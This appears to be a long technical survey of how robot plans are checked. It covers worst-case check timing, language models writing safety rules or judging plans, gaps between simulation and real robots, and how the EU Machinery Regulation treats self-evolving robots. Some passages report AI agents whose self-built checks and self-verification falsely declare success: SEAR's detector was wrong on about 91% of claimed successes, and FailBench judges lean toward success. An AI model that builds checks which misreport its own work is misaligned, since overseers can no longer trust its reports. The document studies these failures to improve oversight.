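Engineers could settle the disagreement by comparing two times for a stated class of tasks. The class might be detours of up to 20 actions through a bay with at most five people, with a load of up to 50 kg and a checker on the robot's own computer. The first time is the longest delay between the observations that a verdict relies on and the executor receiving that verdict, including model building, queueing and any radio delay. The second is the shortest available time *T*, calculated from the top speed, weakest braking and shortest clear distance that the robot might have when a check begins. Both are worst cases because averages could hide the cases in which the robot fails to stop.

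A check can take longer in operation than it ever did in testing. The executor therefore also needs a timer that, if no verdict has arrived, rejects the plan and starts stopping the robot while it still has room to stop. Someone also has to test such time limits on the real hardware. In the drones' first flights, calculating the boxes took up to 16 ms despite a limit of 5 ms, because the program began another pass whenever it had any time left. After the researchers made it predict whether the next pass would fit in the remaining time, the longest calculation took 5.3 ms.

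If a robot can stop and has a working timer, a late check delays it but does not make it less safe, so the test should also report how many acceptable plans are checked in time. Phillips and colleagues measured worst-case times on moving robots, but only for 4 s of motion, not for whole plans. Zheng and colleagues certified complete routes, but did not derive their time limits of 5 and 15 s from a moving robot's stopping distance. A trial that combined the two approaches could show how slowly a robot must drive for a check of its whole plan to finish in time.

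## Whether a learned model can write the rules or give the verdict

Engineers disagree about whether neural networks should have any part in checking a robot's plan. Baxter and colleagues exclude them from the Legitimate step because such networks cannot always ensure that the robot meets its safety requirements. Several recent systems nevertheless use language models to write the rules or judge the plan.

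A model that writes rules passes a formula to a conventional checker, which applies it to every plan in the same way. A person can read the formula first if there is time. A model that gives the verdict reads the plan itself and answers "safe" or "unsafe", and its answer may change if somebody rewords the plan. Baxter and colleagues' objection applies directly to models that give verdicts. It also applies to models that write rules during operation, because nobody reviews those rules before the robot relies on them.

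### A valid rule with the wrong meaning

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models translate written tasks, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, into PDDL planning problems. A parser could read 96.1% of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the task described in the text.

A syntax check can't find this kind of error because it doesn't compare the formula with the original text. It only tests whether the brackets match and whether the formula uses its symbols correctly. Running a planner also shows whether any plan can reach the goal as the model wrote it, but that goal may differ from the one in the original text.

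A model could swap the two actions in the loading-bay rule, ¬*enter* W *scan*, and write ¬*scan* W *enter*, which means "do not scan until the robot has entered". The new formula has the same symbols and grammar, and many plans satisfy it.

| Plan | Correct rule | Swapped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the bay, then scan it | rejected | accepted |
| Scan the bay, then enter it | accepted | rejected |
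| Take another aisle | accepted | accepted |

The automaton for the swapped rule would work perfectly and send the robot into an unscanned bay.

Zuo and colleagues found such errors by comparing each problem with a known correct version. Their algorithm turns both into graphs of objects and facts, fills in whatever the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs match, which takes about 12 ms. A robot that has just written a new rule has no correct version to compare it with, but an engineer could instead test the rule on a few plans that a person has labelled. A person who knows no temporal logic can tell that the first plan in the table is bad and the second is good, and those two labels are enough to expose the swap.

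The 24.8% figure is now out of date. Some of the errors were also formal, because the models kept declaring object types in domains that had no types, which a stricter check could have caught. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave newer models about 60 problems from the same benchmark, with up to two rounds of repair.

| Model | Correct meaning | Correct meaning, given one worked example |
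|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

This is a large improvement, although a model with an error rate of almost 5% could still get 60 problems right in a row. The descriptions were also fairly formal and close to the structure of PDDL. On problems with times and quantities, the two stronger models matched the reference version exactly in at most 25% of cases, even though the automatic checks accepted at least 93% of their answers. An answer can differ from the reference and still be right, so nobody knows how many of the answers that didn't match were wrong. A warehouse operator would need to know, because warehouse rules contain many speeds, distances and loads.

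Models also do well with informal language. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company. People with no experience of PDDL wrote most of these goals. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, with one syntax error in 540 answers. But half of the goals could not be expressed in the available vocabulary, and each model still wrote a formula for two to four of these 45.

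For safety rules, that may be the more dangerous mistake. Suppose a supervisor asks for "never startle anyone", but the robot's vocabulary contains only places and actions. The right answer is that the rule can't be expressed. If the model writes "never sound the horn" instead, the supervisor may believe the robot has the rule she asked for.

### One model for the plan, another for the rules

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a mission planner for farm robots that tries to catch wrong rules automatically. One language model writes the plan and a second writes an LTL formula, both using the farmer's instruction and the same background information. Neither model receives the other's output, although the two must agree on the number of tasks.

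A program then turns the formula into an automaton and generates sample sequences of actions that the automaton accepts. A third model, the arbiter, compares these samples with the instruction. If they don't match, the rule writer tries again. Once the arbiter approves, the model checker SPIN tests the plan against the formula. If the plan fails, it goes back to its writer. The system allows ten retries per mission.

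The samples help the arbiter check whether a formula means what was intended. For the swapped bay rule, one sample would be "enter bay, scan bay", which is much easier to recognise as wrong than the formula. A person can act as the arbiter, but the experiments used a model.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. These included 24 of 25 precisely worded attempts, 19 of 25 vaguely worded ones and all 20 based on requests from real farmers. The system recorded 16 conflicts and resolved ten of them. The results don't separate missions the system refused from missions it wrongly approved, so they give no rate of missed errors.

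The design can miss a mistake in the request because both the plan and the rule are based on that request. In one case, a farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, yet the results list a mission to plant 300 feet as a success in all five attempts, with no conflicts. RoboGuard avoids this problem by withholding the instruction from the model that writes its rules.

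A fixed rule to stay in the field until the mission ends, ¬*leave* U *finish*, could have stopped the robot at the boundary. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems need constraints that could apply to every mission.

### Asking a model for the verdict

The case for letting a model judge the plan itself is that it may notice problems for which nobody wrote a rule. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a robot that tries to pour water into an upside-down glass. A formal checker would accept the plan unless the action's preconditions included the glass's orientation.

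Their system first translates the task into a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). A language model then goes through the plan one action at a time, looking at the neighbouring actions and at facts taken from the formula. It can keep, move or remove the action, or add a missing step before it. The formula only provides hints for the model, and no conventional program checks the plan against it.

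Grigorev and colleagues tested this on household plans written by a small language model and compared the results with reference plans.

| Version | Ordering errors per plan | Missing actions per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 16.48 | 10.28 |
| Checked by Llama 3.2 (1B) | 15.12 | 11.18 |
| Checked by Claude | 9.47 | 10.17 |
| Checked by Claude, without LTL | 9.80 | 10.25 |

Claude improved the order of the actions considerably, but hardly any of the improvement came from the logic. It also left more than ten actions missing from the average plan, and the smaller model, Llama, made the omissions worse. The ordering measure is harsh because one extra step at the start can put every later step in the wrong position. More importantly, the study counted differences from a reference plan rather than hazards, so it doesn't show how many dangerous plans the judge would approve.

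Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as a critic to judge whether a PDDL problem matched its description. A manual review of 24 verdicts agreed with only 13. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful problems and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. In one set of tests, repairs based on feedback from the critic and other checks reduced the share of exact matches from 66.7% to 56.7%. A wrong verdict can therefore make a correct answer worse as well as allow an incorrect one to pass. The sample is tiny, and a stronger model might do much better, since the critic was weak by current standards.

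RuleGraph also relies on a language model's verdicts, but it did better and let no harmful plan through. However, Taheri and colleagues tested it on fewer than 170 requests, so its true miss rate could still be almost 2%.

### Judging what the robot has done

Researchers have tested learned judges more widely on finished attempts than on proposed plans. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collects 2,197 attempts by robots to handle objects, drawn from 14 public sources, and tests whether 13 models can tell if each attempt succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

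The models did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to declare success, and more reasoning didn't fix this. The five models built to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose models. The test did not include this year's largest models. It also excluded planning failures, so the 0.77 is not an estimate of how well a model would judge a detour before the robot drives it.

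*SEAR* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in judging outcomes. In one run, a robot agent without an external judge had to build its own success detector. It calibrated the detector on 16 attempts, of which only three were failures, and in all three nothing had moved. The detector later declared 699 successes and was wrong about 91% of them. The robot also used the detector's verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object.

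The agent saved the detector's verdict in its memory as a fact, and the mistake carried over into every later session. The run scored 4.6% overall, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%. This was a single run, and scores in these experiments vary widely, so the 91% is not a typical error rate. The run shows what can happen when nobody outside the system tests a check a model built.

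*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a small external audit for agents that rewrite their own code and tests. The agent can keep changing its tests, but each new version must also pass the audit before deployment. For the warehouse, an engineer could keep a set of labelled plans that neither the planner nor the rule writer can read or edit, and test every new learned checker on them.

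A learned judge's objections may also be more reliable than its approvals. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten software agents that almost always checked their own work. The agents were usually right when they reported an error, but they missed many errors.

### When two checkers miss the same plan

If one checker is unreliable, an engineer can add a second, but the benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The probability that both miss an unsafe plan is

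P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose each of two checkers misses 5% of unsafe plans. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of unsafe plans. If the second misses half of the plans the first misses, both miss 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

| Out of 10,000 unsafe plans | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| First checker misses | 500 | 500 |
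| Second checker misses | 500 | 500 |
| Both miss | 25 | 250 |

Each checker looks equally good on its own in both columns, so testing them separately can't reveal the difference. An engineer has to run both checkers on the same unsafe plans. With 1,000 such plans, two or three missed by both checkers would suggest that their misses are independent, while 25 would suggest a large overlap.

In the farm planner, the plan and the rules are likely to share errors because they come from two copies of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that sharing even trivial information between the two copies introduced bias, and they chose GPT-5 as the arbiter because it comes from a different company. But all three models receive the same instruction, so a mistake in it can affect all of their outputs.

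A fixed-rule checker and a learned judge might miss different hazards, since the checker misses those that nobody wrote a rule for, while the judge may misjudge one that a simple rule would catch. Both can still rely on the same faulty sensor reading, and requiring a plan to pass both will also cause more safe plans to be rejected. If each wrongly rejects 5% of safe plans, independently of the other, together they reject 9.75%.

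### Hazards that nobody listed

Supporters of learned checkers reply to Baxter and colleagues that fixed rules can't cover every hazard in an open setting. An engineer can write a rule about forklifts in the bay, but may not think of a leaking battery or visiting schoolchildren. A formal checker would then correctly report that a route past the battery breaks no rule, but the robot would be no safer than if a neural network had wrongly approved the route.

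Fixed rules can list what is allowed instead of every hazard. For example, a rule could let the robot enter only areas where every object is known and approved. That would keep it out of an area with an unfamiliar puddle, but also out of one with a harmless but unapproved cardboard box. A person or a model would still have to recognise that the puddle is not part of the floor. Both kinds of checker can fail against forms of misuse they were not built for.

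The two approaches can also work together if the learned model may only add restrictions. The checker would then require

φ = φ_fixed and φ_learned

where people write φ_fixed in advance and a model writes φ_learned for the current scene. Every plan that satisfies φ also satisfies φ_fixed, so a bad learned rule can block a plan but can't make the checker accept one that breaks a fixed rule. A learned judge could have the same limited role, with the power to reject a plan but not to approve one that the formal checker has rejected.

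This would preserve most of what Baxter and colleagues want, because no neural network could override the fixed requirements. But a model's mistakes could still cause harm. Suppose a fixed rule requires the robot to switch the oven off before it leaves the kitchen, and a model adds "never switch the oven off", a wrong rule that RoboGuard's model once wrote. No plan for leaving would then pass, so the robot would stay in the kitchen with the oven on. The conflict would be easy to detect, though, and the robot could call a person.

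### A test on the same plans

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare the approaches on the same changed plans. The designers would first finalise their rules, models and prompts. Independent safety staff would then collect plans from a working site and label them safe or unsafe. Some unsafe plans should involve hazards that the fixed rules name, and others hazards that nobody had listed.

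Each plan would go through a formal checker with fixed rules, the same checker with model-written rules, a learned judge, and the combination in which learned models can only add restrictions. The researchers should report both the unsafe plans accepted and the safe plans rejected, because a checker could avoid accepting unsafe plans by rejecting every plan. They should also reword each plan several times to test whether the learned judge's verdict changes. To support a claim, at 95% confidence, that a checker misses fewer than 1% of unsafe plans, it would need to catch all 299 in a test set. Supporting the same claim for the unlisted hazards would require catching all of a separate 299.

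If the fixed rules caught nearly all the unlisted hazards and blocked little more useful work than the learned checkers did, there would be little reason to accept the risks of a learned checker. If they missed many hazards that the learned checkers caught, leaving those checkers out would make the robot less safe. To replace the fixed rules, the learned checkers would also have to match them on the listed hazards. If they fell short, they could still be worth adding as a second check. The closest existing comparison is between RoboGuard and RuleGraph, but the designers of those two systems wrote the test requests themselves.

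## Whether a plan that passes in the model is safe on the robot

Suppose the warehouse has correct rules and a checker that applies them without error. Under these rules, the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person, and it must never cross the pedestrian walkway. The checker accepts the detour through the loading bay, but the robot can still hit somebody, because the checker tested the plan against a model of the bay that may differ from the real one.

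Engineers who check plans in advance argue that a good model is accurate enough, and that nobody can test every plan around real people. Those who prefer to safeguard the robot's motion respond that nobody knows how large the model's errors are until the robot moves.

### How the bay can differ from its model

A perception gap opens when the robot fails to see something that is there, such as a worker crouching behind a stack of crates.

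A map gap occurs when the bay changes after mapping. Suppose site staff then repaint the walkway six metres further along. A route that avoids the old walkway may cross the new one.

A dynamics gap means the robot moves differently from its model. In the model, the robot brakes at 0.8 m/s² and needs 0.9 m to stop from 1.2 m/s. If the crate and worn tyres reduce the real braking rate to 0.5 m/s², it needs 1.44 m. If a worker stands 1.2 m ahead when the robot starts to brake, the plan passes the check, but the robot hits her at about 0.5 m/s.

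A motion guard can respond to the hidden worker once she steps into view. It won't stop the robot from crossing the walkway, because the robot can do that at a safe distance from everybody. The wrong braking rate is worse, because the guard uses the same rate to decide when to brake. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to move and the fallback. Engineers therefore have good reason to measure the braking rate more carefully than most other numbers in the model.

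### What the TurtleBot's simulator left out

Baxter and colleagues tested their MAPLE-K loop in a simulator before trying it on the TurtleBot 4, the small robot that spins to compensate when its laser scanner is partly blocked. In simulation, an extra program faked the blockages. The loop averaged recent scans to estimate which directions were blocked, then planned the shortest series of spins that would bring them into view.

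On the physical robot, noise in the scans looked like small, brief blockages, so the robot sometimes spun unnecessarily. The scanner's driver, the program that passes on its readings, did not follow the specification of ROS 2, the robot's operating framework. This made it hard to tell a blocked direction from one in which the nearest object was out of range. Neither problem had appeared in simulation. Baxter and colleagues attribute this to the existing simulations of the scanner, and say that checking the data for each type of robot can solve both problems without changes to the generated code.

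A check of the spins alone would probably have missed both faults, because a pointless spin can still be safe. A needless spin delays a small robot by a few seconds, but it is a risk when a warehouse robot is carrying a 40 kg crate in a narrow aisle. The driver fault could be more serious. If the software treated a blocked direction as open floor, the robot might drive towards somebody its sensors couldn't detect. Baxter and colleagues don't report that this happened. They write that the robot navigated effectively, at reduced speed, in many scenarios with heavy blockage, but they give no success rates, so we can't tell from their tests how much performance fell from the simulator to the real robot.

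### From simulated success to real success

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did count both in *ReSkill*. Their system uses a coding agent to write a robot's program and improve it in simulation. For each of eight tabletop tasks, they rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator from a single demonstration and developed a program there. They then ran each program, unchanged, ten times in simulation and ten times on the robot.

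| Tasks | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Six simpler tasks, such as putting an apple in a bowl | 60 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Sorting a block with both arms | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sweeping a block into a dustpan | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All eight | 72 of 80 | 62 of 80 |

Sixty runs without a failure would normally support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the six simpler programs fail less than 5% of the time. On the robot, they failed in 8 of 60 trials (13%).

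Sun and colleagues classified all 18 real failures by the first step that went wrong. Six were perception failures, for instance when reflections hid an object from the image software. Eight happened during contact, mostly when the brush lost the block or the block slipped as one arm passed it to the other. In the remaining four, sensing errors made the robot move on to its next step too early or too late. None came from an outdated map, but the researchers reset the scene before every trial, so the map had little chance to become outdated.

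The size of the drop also depends on the robot. *RESET* (2026) describes programs that succeeded in 223 of 280 real trials on four robots. On three of the robots, the real success rate was within about six percentage points of the simulated one, but the fourth, a Unitree G1 humanoid, succeeded in 33% of its real trials, compared with 84% in simulation.

*RESET* also reports a more useful comparison. After each real trial on two of the robots, the researchers recreated the arrangement of objects in simulation and ran the same program. On one robot, an xTrainer, the simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of trials, but the robot succeeded in 91% of its trials, so always predicting success would have been right 91% of the time. The result for the other robot, an ARX LIFT2, is stronger evidence that the simulation can predict real outcomes, because the outcomes matched in 90% of trials, while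 always predicting success would have been right in only 76%.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic RSR*, rebuilt 18 workspaces in simulation from video and had an AI agent develop a program for a task in each. The agent solved ten tasks in simulation, and eight of them also succeeded on the robot. With so few tasks, the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The agent could also look again, retry and adjust its approach on the real robot, so the result doesn't show how often a fixed plan would transfer. A safety mechanism on the robot refused any action outside set limits. The researchers counted completed tasks, so the result also doesn't show whether the mechanism had to block any actions.

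Comparisons like these are rare. In their survey of AI-written robot programs, Li and colleagues list the link between simulation and reality among the details that current reports seldom include.

### Sixteen emergency stops

A plan can also look right against recorded data but fail as soon as the robot moves. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent develop controllers that insert a motorised endoscope through an opening. They had recordings of an endoscope steering towards a target and of another advancing through a model colon, but none of an insertion. The agent combined steering and advancing in one controller. One part steered, and when it had predicted little bending four times in a row, a gate opened and the controller pushed the endoscope forward.

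The agent replayed the recordings through this controller, and the gate opened more often when the endoscope was well aligned, as intended. On the physical endoscope, the controller completed none of 16 insertions. It lunged forward in every attempt, typically after 0.15 seconds, and each attempt needed an emergency stop.

In a replay, the controller's commands don't affect the next image, because the recording is fixed. On the real device, each push changes the camera's view and what the tip touches. The recordings contained none of the situations that the lunges created, and the controller had no way to stop on contact. Low error on recorded data can also mislead in other ways. Ng and colleagues found that repeating the previous recorded command, without using the image, gave a lower error than their learned controllers.

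The agent then developed a different type of controller over four generations, partly by learning from failed attempts where not to push forward.

| Controller | Insertions completed | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a gate | 0 of 16 | 16 |
| Imitation of recorded commands | 0 of 21 | 0 |
| New type, first generation | 2 of 21 | 5 |
| New type, fourth generation | 17 of 21 | 0 |

The two controllers that completed no insertions would have scored the same on task success, but they differed completely in how often somebody had to stop them. *ReSkill*, *RESET* and *Agentic RSR* mainly report task success, so they show how well simulation predicts whether a robot will finish a job, but not how well it predicts whether someone will get hurt. Task success also ignores the severity of a failure, so dropping an apple counts the same as dropping a 40 kg crate. The fourth generation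 had no emergency stops, but its true rate could still be up to 13% of attempts, at 95% confidence.

### Watching the assumptions

Since a model will always differ somewhat from the bay, engineers can have a monitor check whether the assumptions behind an approval still hold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that each monitored assumption have a named signal, a rate at which the signal is updated, and somebody with the authority to resolve a problem, as well as a threshold and a timed response. For the detour, part of the list might be:

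| Assumption | Signal | Approval lapses if | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes at 0.8 m/s² or better | Wheel speed during every stop | A stop is weaker than that | Maintenance engineer |
| The map matches the bay | Version number of the site plan | The map has an older number | Whoever maintains the map |
| The robot can see its route | Share of the next 5 m of floor in view, ten times a second | Less than 95% is in view | The program, once the view clears |

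No sensor can report a worker it can't see, so the monitor in the last row checks the view instead. The braking monitor can detect weak brakes only when the robot brakes, which may be too late. The map monitor works only if the staff who repaint the walkway also update the site plan. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists similar ways monitors can fail, including stale information, wrong thresholds and so many alerts that people stop reading them.

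The monitor also needs a sensible response to violations. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, a monitor checks some conditions before each action and others afterwards. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor rejects every later action, so the planner can't restart it. But if "cross the bay" is a single action, the monitor makes no checks during the crossing. A permanent halt could also leave the robot in the lorry lane. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which tested a verified stopping function on a nuclear inspection robot, suggests storing waypoints that a separate verified program could use to guide the robot back.

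### Margins and what they cost

If engineers know roughly how wrong a figure might be, they can check the plan against an unfavourable value. The table adds one allowance at a time to the distance the robot needs at 1.2 m/s, leaving out its reaction time.

| What the check allows for | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|
| Braking at 0.8 m/s², worker standing still | 0.90 m |
| Braking at only 0.5 m/s² | 1.44 m |
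| Also an error of 0.15 m in the measured distance | 1.59 m |
| Also the worker walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 5.19 m |

The last step is so large because weak brakes take 2.4 seconds to stop the robot, and the worker covers 3.6 m in that time. If the robot can see only 4 m ahead, it has to slow to 0.97 m/s, which is tolerable. At a corner with 2 m of visibility, the limit falls to 0.52 m/s. Combining enough worst cases can leave a robot with no acceptable plan.

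A digital twin also needs margins. In the scenes that Li, Feng and colleagues rebuilt from video, distances differed from the reference values by 8 cm on average, and the reference values were also estimated from the video. A 5 cm clearance in such a twin is smaller than that average difference, so it is weak evidence that the real robot will clear the obstacle.

Margins cover only quantities known to be uncertain. They also work better for small numerical errors than for changes in layout. For example, an extra 15 cm around the old walkway does not protect anyone on the new one, six metres away.

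### Updating the world model after each action

The robot's own actions create some of the gaps in its map. Once it sets the crate down in the bay, the earlier map is out of date. REALM, the system in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, updates its world model after every planned action. It moves the object to its planned position in the model, then uses images to fill in whatever the object used to hide. If the updated model passes a set of checks, it replaces the old one, and REALM rebuilds the planning and collision maps from it before the next instruction.

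In a test based on a photographed garden, the robot had to take a ball from under a table, leave it beside a conifer and later fetch it again. With the original map, the robot would have gone back to the table. REALM found the ball within 2 cm of the predicted position, 3.7 m from its old position.

That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the plans ran only in simulation and REALM located the ball in images rendered from its own updated model, where it had just placed the ball. In the version tested, images could change the ball's appearance and the background in the model, but not the ball's planned position. If a real gripper had dropped the ball on the way, the model would still have shown it beside the conifer. The dissertation acknowledges that a physical robot would need new observations to correct such errors and to notice changes it did not cause, such as a repainted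 walkway.

Those observations can be wrong too. In a simulated tool-storage task in *ReSkill*, 24 of the last 26 failed attempts passed the program's own checks of each step.

### Trying a manoeuvre where it can do little harm

A short physical test can measure values that would otherwise have to be guessed in the model. The RoboSAPIENS project plans such a test for Gunnerus, a research ship belonging to the Norwegian university NTNU. The ship's thrusters were refitted in 2015 and its hull was lengthened by 5 m in 2018, so the precise model of the original vessel no longer matches it. To collect data for a new model, the ship has to sail a zig-zag course, which is safe only with enough clearance from nearby objects and structures. The project's trustworthiness checker therefore has to vet the manoeuvre like any other command.

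The warehouse robot could do a braking test in an empty aisle before it takes the crate into the bay. If it stops from 1.2 m/s in 1.44 m, its braking rate is 1.2²/(2 × 1.44) = 0.5 m/s², and the checker can use that figure instead of 0.8 m/s². The test takes seconds, but a result from a dry aisle may not hold on a damp bay floor, and one stop gives little information about how much the braking varies. Some tests are also too dangerous to run with a person, so engineers would need a dummy to check, for example, whether the robot would stop for a worker who steps out from behind a lorry.

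*SimEX* (2026) provides evidence that a few physical trials can greatly improve programs developed in simulation. Its system developed programs in simulation for three tasks, including folding a towel, and then used five physical trials per task, or about ten minutes of robot time, to correct them. A person reset the scene between trials. The corrected programs then succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for a method that went straight from simulation to the robot. No other method succeeded more than 3 times, even though the adaptive ones had the same five trials, so the benefit depends heavily on how a system uses the results. Five trials can expose a fault that occurs half the time, but they will usually miss one that occurs once in a hundred attempts.

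### Hazards per approved plan

A warehouse could measure directly how much these gaps matter by dividing the number of hazards that approved plans cause on its robots by the number of plans approved. It needs both numbers because two hazards in a year could come from 200 approved plans or from 200,000.

The operator would have to define a hazard before starting the count. The definition might include any collision, dropped load or emergency stop, and any moment when a moving robot comes within 0.5 m of a person. The count should include near misses because they are more common than injuries and provide information sooner. It should also include interventions by the motion guard, which could otherwise hide a long series of bad approvals. If the operator also records whether each hazard came from perception, the map, the dynamics or a missing rule, engineers can tell which remedy is failing.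 They could also compare the hazard rate with the rate predicted in rehearsal.

A fleet that makes 100 plan changes a day would have to run for about a month without a hazard to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one approved plan in 1,000 causes a hazard. It would need more than eight years to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, and by then the robots, the software and the bay would all have changed. To gather enough evidence sooner, operators would have to pool their records and use the same definitions. Ng and colleagues' count of emergency stops per attempt is the closest figure to a hazard rate per approved plan, but it covers at most 21 attempts per controller on a laboratory bench.

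## Whether the law treats a changed plan as a changed machine

Before a manufacturer sells a robot in the European Union, it has to assess the risks and declare that the robot meets the legal safety requirements. The robot may then change its plans thousands of times a month. Nearly all of these changes are ordinary operation, which the original assessment should cover. If a change goes beyond that assessment, somebody may have to assess the robot again and take responsibility for the result.

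The most important rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers warehouse robots and factory robot arms, but leaves ships, aircraft and most road vehicles to other laws.

### When a modification is substantial

The regulation's term for a change that requires a new assessment is "substantial modification". A change has to meet all of these conditions:

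- It alters the robot, by physical or digital means, after the robot has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A change can be dangerous without being substantial because of the condition about protective measures. Suppose a technician raises the robot's top speed, and the only remedy is to train the staff in the bay. The risk has increased, but nobody has to add a guard or reinforce the robot, so on a literal reading the modification is not substantial. Employers still have duties of their own, such as the requirement in a separate 2009 directive to have work equipment inspected after modifications that could make it unsafe.

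Anyone who carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, except consumers who modify their own robots for their own use. A warehouse company that did so would have to assess the risks, write the technical documentation, run the conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements) and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies. It would not have to repeat this for other machines that the change doesn't affect. The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who installs extra software before delivery could therefore take on duties that a warehouse making the same change would not.

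These duties fall on a "natural or legal person", and a robot is neither. If a robot's own learning produced a substantial modification, the regulation does not make clear whether the person who carried it out would be the manufacturer, who built in the learning, or the operator, who left it switched on. The manufacturer seems the better answer, because its risk assessment has to cover hazards it could foresee from the way the robot is intended to evolve. No court can have ruled on this under these rules, because the definition does not apply until January 2027.

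### Limits on robots that keep learning

The EU Machinery Regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, but it does not define "self-evolving". A planner that retrains overnight on the previous day's traffic jams would seem to qualify. A fixed search algorithm that calculates a new route probably would not, because the algorithm stays the same. It is harder to say whether the term covers a neural network that the manufacturer trained before sale and then froze.

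The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. This is close to the view that people should approve limits in advance and let the robot replan within them. But the regulation doesn't specify how narrowly the manufacturer must define the space. Defining it as "any indoor floor" would hardly restrict the robot, while defining it as a single route would rule out every detour.

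Another requirement applies to machines whether or not they learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. A robot may therefore learn a faster route, but it may not learn to save time by stopping closer to people if that makes the stop unsafe.

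A machine in automatic mode may change its operating conditions without human intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation therefore gives little support for requiring a person to approve every plan change. Where relevant, it requires manufacturers to ensure that self-evolving machines tell operators clearly what they are going to do and why. A robot turning into the bay might announce "Aisle 4 blocked, crossing the loading bay".

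If an autonomous mobile machine needs a remote supervisory function, that function may only let the supervisor start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive, and its control system must perform the safety functions itself even when the supervisor gives an order. The permitted actions do not include approving a detour. A designer could argue that approval is a kind of restart if the robot has stopped to request it, but it would be safer to put route approvals in the fleet control system, separate from the supervisory function.

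Manufacturers can assess most robots themselves, but they need an outside body, called a notified body, to assess systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. This affects the dispute about learned checkers, because the Legitimate step probably performs a safety function if the manufacturer relies on it to keep people safe. A checker that kept learning would then probably need outside assessment, but one with fixed rules would not.

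### Whether the old directive bans learned robots

RoboSAPIENS researchers have written that a requirement in the Machinery Directive makes it illegal to use any robot with a learned element in its control system. They consider this too strict, and their project aims to show that engineers can sometimes provide enough evidence of safety for such robots.

The claim that the directive bans learning machines outright goes too far. The recitals of the Machinery Regulation, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, note that machinery capable of learning new actions is already on the market. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report that found "a number of gaps" in product safety law, including the directive, with regard to AI and robotics. This does not prove that every learning machine on the market was legal, but it is strong evidence against a general ban, because the Commission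 would be unlikely to describe a law that banned the technology in this way.

The researchers may have had the directive's rules on control systems in mind. Under these rules, errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way where this could be hazardous. A manufacturer would find this very hard to demonstrate for a neural network that decides when to brake, but much easier for one that only proposes routes, if a conventional guard keeps the robot away from people. The directive therefore makes learning difficult to rely on for safety, but does not prohibit every learned element.

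The new regulation is clearer on this point. It sets out how manufacturers must have self-evolving safety functions assessed, which implies that such functions can lawfully be sold.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. An AI system in a robot is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU product laws, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment of that product. Other systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, but this rarely applies to planning a robot's route.

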